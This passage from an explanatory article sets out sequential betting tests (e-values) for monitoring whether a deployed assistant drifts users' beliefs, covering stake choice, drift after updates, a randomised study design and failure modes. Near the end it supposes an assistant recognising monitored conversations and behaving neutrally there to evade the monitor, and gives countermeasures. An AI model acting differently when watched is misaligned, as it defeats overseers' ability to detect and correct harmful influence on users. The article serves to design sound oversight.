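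These are averages, and individual waits vary widely. For a drift of 0.02, half of the alarms come within about 450 conversations, but the researcher needs about 870 for an 80% chance of an alarm. An ordinary test with a single planned look needs 620 for the same chance of detecting that drift. Being able to look at any time therefore requires about 40% more data here, though she can stop much sooner if the drift is large. Molitor and colleagues found a similar loss of sensitivity when they reanalysed a survey that asked 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers. Ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 effects, and anytime-valid intervals excluded it for 20.

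The researcher doesn't know the drift in advance, so she can't know the best stake. If she bets half the best stake, she needs a third more conversations, and her money doesn't grow at all if she bets twice the best stake. A stake of 0.5, which is ideal for a drift of 0.02, is therefore useless for a drift of 0.01. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) identifies the choice of stakes as the main influence on how well such methods perform. One solution is to divide the money equally among stakes of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The fifth with the most suitable stake then has to grow a hundredfold by itself, so a drift of 0.02 takes up to about 960 conversations to detect instead of 600. The researcher can also adjust a single stake as she learns, as long as she sets the stake on each conversation using only earlier ones.

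A monitor that runs indefinitely will eventually detect any constant drift, however harmless. If a slightly unbalanced list of questions causes a drift of 0.002, the alarm will come after about 60,000 conversations, which a popular assistant may hold within minutes. The researcher should therefore set a tolerance, such as 0.01, and multiply her wealth by 1 + stake × (belief change − 0.01). If the drift is at most 0.01, her expected wealth won't grow, so the 5% guarantee still holds. The detection time then depends on how far the drift exceeds the tolerance, so a drift of 0.02 takes 2,400 conversations to detect.

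### Drift that begins after an update

An assistant may be harmless for months and then change. The test is slower to detect the change if the researcher has been losing money on bets in the meantime. With a stake of 0.25 and no drift, wealth typically shrinks from 1 to about 0.05 over 2,400 conversations. If an update then introduces a drift of 0.01, the researcher needs another 2,400 conversations to get back to 1, and 2,400 more to reach 20.

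If she knows when the updates happen, she can open a new account with a wealth of 1 at each one. Each account then has a 5% risk of a false alarm. To keep the total risk at 5%, she can instead start the first account with 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8 and so on, and raise an alarm when the combined wealth reaches 20.

But she may not know the dates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks over more than four months on 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model) and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) says these changes may include further training, compression of the model or new standing instructions.

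For unknown dates, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, provide a general method with explicit limits on the average delay. In one version, the researcher opens a new account before every conversation and adds up all the accounts:

new total = (old total + 1) × (1 + stake × belief change)

Without drift, the expected total rises by 1 per conversation, because she adds that much new money each time. The average number of conversations before a false alarm is therefore at least the alarm threshold. A threshold of 20 would be far too low, but a threshold of 100,000 allows at most one false alarm per 100,000 conversations on average. With a stake of 0.25, the account that opens just as a drift of 0.01 begins will reach this threshold after about 9,200 conversations, so the average delay is no longer than that. The guarantee is weaker than Ville's, since this monitor will eventually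 raise a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) also uses accounts with different starting dates, to check whether a model's stated probabilities have stopped matching outcomes.

A separate monitor can find the dates with less work. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends a fixed set of prompts to live endpoints every few hours and accumulates e-values as evidence that the answers have changed. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware after a machine failed. In controlled trials it caught most changes at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect that answers had become slightly more predictable. When such a monitor reports a change, the researcher can open a new account and count only later conversations.

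*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other things that change after release, including the users, their prompts and the documents a system retrieves. A drift that begins after an update may therefore have a cause other than the update. To check, the researcher can keep the previous version running for a random share of users.

### Many topics at once

An assistant might be neutral on most subjects and push users on one. Suppose the researcher keeps a separate account for each of 50 topics. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on one another. She can therefore average the 50 accounts and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20, with no further correction. But if only one topic has a drift, its account has to reach nearly 1,000 to bring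 the average to 20, which takes 2.3 times as many conversations on that topic as reaching 20 in that account alone.

The average doesn't identify the topic. To name one while keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 50 at 5%, she needs that topic's account to reach 1,000. Molitor and colleagues recommend a less strict procedure called e-BH, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the topics she names. She finds the largest number k for which the top k accounts each hold at least 1,000 / k, then names those k topics. Ten topics whose accounts each hold 100 would qualify together, although none would alone. She has to use the current balances, because an account's highest balance to date is not an e-process.

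She can also move conversations to the topics that look most suspicious. In the audits that Zhou and colleagues describe, the auditor picks each kind of test case after seeing earlier results, and every choice counts as a bet. In simulations, this sometimes gave a verdict after only 20 observations. The researcher's test also remains valid if she chooses the topic and the stake before each conversation. An alarm then means that at least one topic has a drift, but it no longer measures the average across topics.

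Several recent systems apply e-processes to AI, including *E-valuator* (2025), which checks an AI agent's work step by step for signs that it will end in a wrong answer. Like Stability Monitor, it tests a model's output. A monitor of beliefs has to collect data from people, so it is harder to design.

### A design for a deployed assistant

The following design would suit an operator who gives outside researchers access to its users.

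1. **People.** A lottery picks adults from all active accounts and invites them to a paid study of opinions. Each person takes part once. The researcher records every invitation, including those that people ignore.
2. **Claims.** The researcher prepares 10,000 checkable claims on unrelated subjects, with the mix of true and false ones described earlier, and writes down which direction counts as up for each. After she has set her stake, a computer draws one claim for the next person.
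3. **Timing.** People give their probability a few days before the conversation, among questions on other subjects, and again just before it. They give it a third time right after the conversation, and a random fifth give it once more a month later.
4. **Control.** A coin toss decides whether the person discusses the claim with the assistant or has a conversation of the same length about something neutral. If the aim is to judge an update, the control group instead discusses the claim with the previous version.
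5. **Accounts.** The researcher publishes the tolerance, the rule for setting stakes and the alarm threshold before she starts.

She bets on a signed change, which is the change in the person's belief from the second answer to the third, with the sign reversed if the person was in the control group. If the assistant has no more effect on the average belief than the control does, the signed change averages zero. Its average is half the difference between the groups, and halving the drift quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a drift of 0.02 therefore takes 2,400 conversations, half of them controls, and a tolerance of 0.01 raises the total to 9,600. She can also turn the slope test into a bet by running a second account, with a stake proportional to the person's first answer minus 0.5.

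The pool of claims must be large because an assistant may give everyone the same answer to the same claim. By the earlier calculation, an honest assistant's mistakes would then produce a chance drift of about 0.011 over 500 claims, enough to cause alarms, but only about 0.0024 over 10,000. Reducing it to 0.001 would take nearly 58,000 unrelated claims. Most studies therefore cannot meet the requirement in the bottom row of the sample-size table, even if they have plenty of conversations.

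People may not want an operator to know what they believe about politics or their health. *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) presents a method that adds random noise to the evidence so that it reveals little about any one person. In the paper's example of monitoring a predictive model, the private e-values closely matched the ordinary ones. The method works in batches, so the researcher would check after each batch instead of after each conversation.

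### Where the monitor can fail

Ville's inequality guarantees a limit on false alarms only if the average change is zero when the assistant is harmless. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) show how a monitor can fail when the assumption behind its guarantee doesn't hold. They attached an anytime-valid monitor to a system that corrects forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic. The monitor's guarantee required every ordering of its readings to be equally likely. It raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data with this property, but in all 135 runs on real data that nobody had tampered with. The e-detectors they tried also raised false alarms in all 135.

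They advise testing the whole monitor when there should be no effect to detect. For beliefs, the researcher can toss a coin to choose between two identical copies of the assistant and run the full procedure with the same surveys and stakes. If the account reaches 20 in more than about one trial in twenty, something in the procedure is broken.

Missing answers are probably the greatest threat to the test. Suppose half the users rise by 0.2 and half fall by 0.2, so there is no drift. If 80% of those who rose complete the final survey but only 70% of those who fell do, perhaps because the conversation annoyed them, the recorded changes average +0.013. Equal response rates in the two groups don't rule this out, because 75% of the control group might also respond, regardless of how their beliefs changed. The safest rule is to count every missing person in the assistant group as having fallen to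 0 and every missing person in the control group as having risen to 1. If the test still raises an alarm, missing answers can't be the cause. But if everyone starts at 0.5 and 2% are missing from each group, the rule subtracts about 0.02 from the difference between the groups, which is as large as the drift in question. The researcher therefore has to pay people enough that nearly all of them finish, and her conclusions still don't cover people who decline the original invitation.

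Repeat users are easier to handle. Some people's beliefs may tend to rise and others' to fall, with an average change of zero. If someone whose beliefs tend to rise returns 250 times, and her belief rises by 0.05 on a new question each time, betting with a stake of 0.25 will turn a starting wealth of 1 into more than 20 on her conversations alone. Inviting each person only once prevents this. If the researcher has to use existing data with repeat users, she should average each user's changes and make one bet per user, as Molitor and colleagues treat all of a respondent's answers as a single unit.

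News affects many users on the same day. Without a control group, a court ruling that raises everyone's belief by 0.1 could multiply the researcher's wealth a hundredfold in 200 conversations. A control group makes the signed changes cancel on average, but only if both groups run at the same time, so last month's users can't serve as controls.

Asking people for a prior can make them stick to it (see the first section). The control group doesn't correct for this, because a neutral chat gives them no reason to change their answer, so the monitor would underestimate the assistant's influence on people who never see a survey. To measure that influence, the researcher can ask a random quarter of people for their belief only at the end, and bet on the difference between that answer and 0.5. If final beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3, this takes 2.25 times as many conversations.

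Finally, the assistant or its operator may adapt to the monitor. They can't use this to manufacture false alarms. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each bet before choosing the distribution of the next observation, as long as its mean stays the same. Evasion is a more serious problem. If the assistant recognises 80% of the monitored conversations and behaves neutrally in them, a drift of 0.02 will look like 0.004, and the test will need 25 times as many conversations. The researcher should therefore keep the surveys out of the chat window, keep the list of claims secret, and compare the assistant's answers in monitored conversations with its answers to similar questions from other users. The test would also miss an assistant that changes what people do without changing their average belief, as the letting agency's did.

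### What an alarm shows

Suppose the account in this design reaches 20 with a tolerance of 0.01. If the randomisation worked and nearly everyone answered, then either the assistant raised people's stated beliefs by more than 0.01 relative to the control conversation, on average over this pool of claims, or the researcher has seen an event that had at most a 5% chance of ever happening.

An alarm doesn't mean that the assistant is 95% likely to have caused a drift. If researchers monitor 100 assistants and only one of them drifts, they can expect one true alarm and up to five false ones. Researchers also can't tell from the alarm why beliefs rose. To look for the cause, they have to read the conversations and run experiments like those in the section on misjudged sources.

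If no alarm comes, she can still report which drifts the data have ruled out. She runs a separate account against every possible size of drift and keeps the sizes whose accounts have stayed below 20. These sizes form a confidence sequence, a range that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true drift at every check. In the coin-toss design, with stakes tuned for 10,000 conversations, the range after the last conversation would extend about 0.011 either side of the estimate. An ordinary interval would extend 0.008, but it would be valid only if she had waited until then to look.
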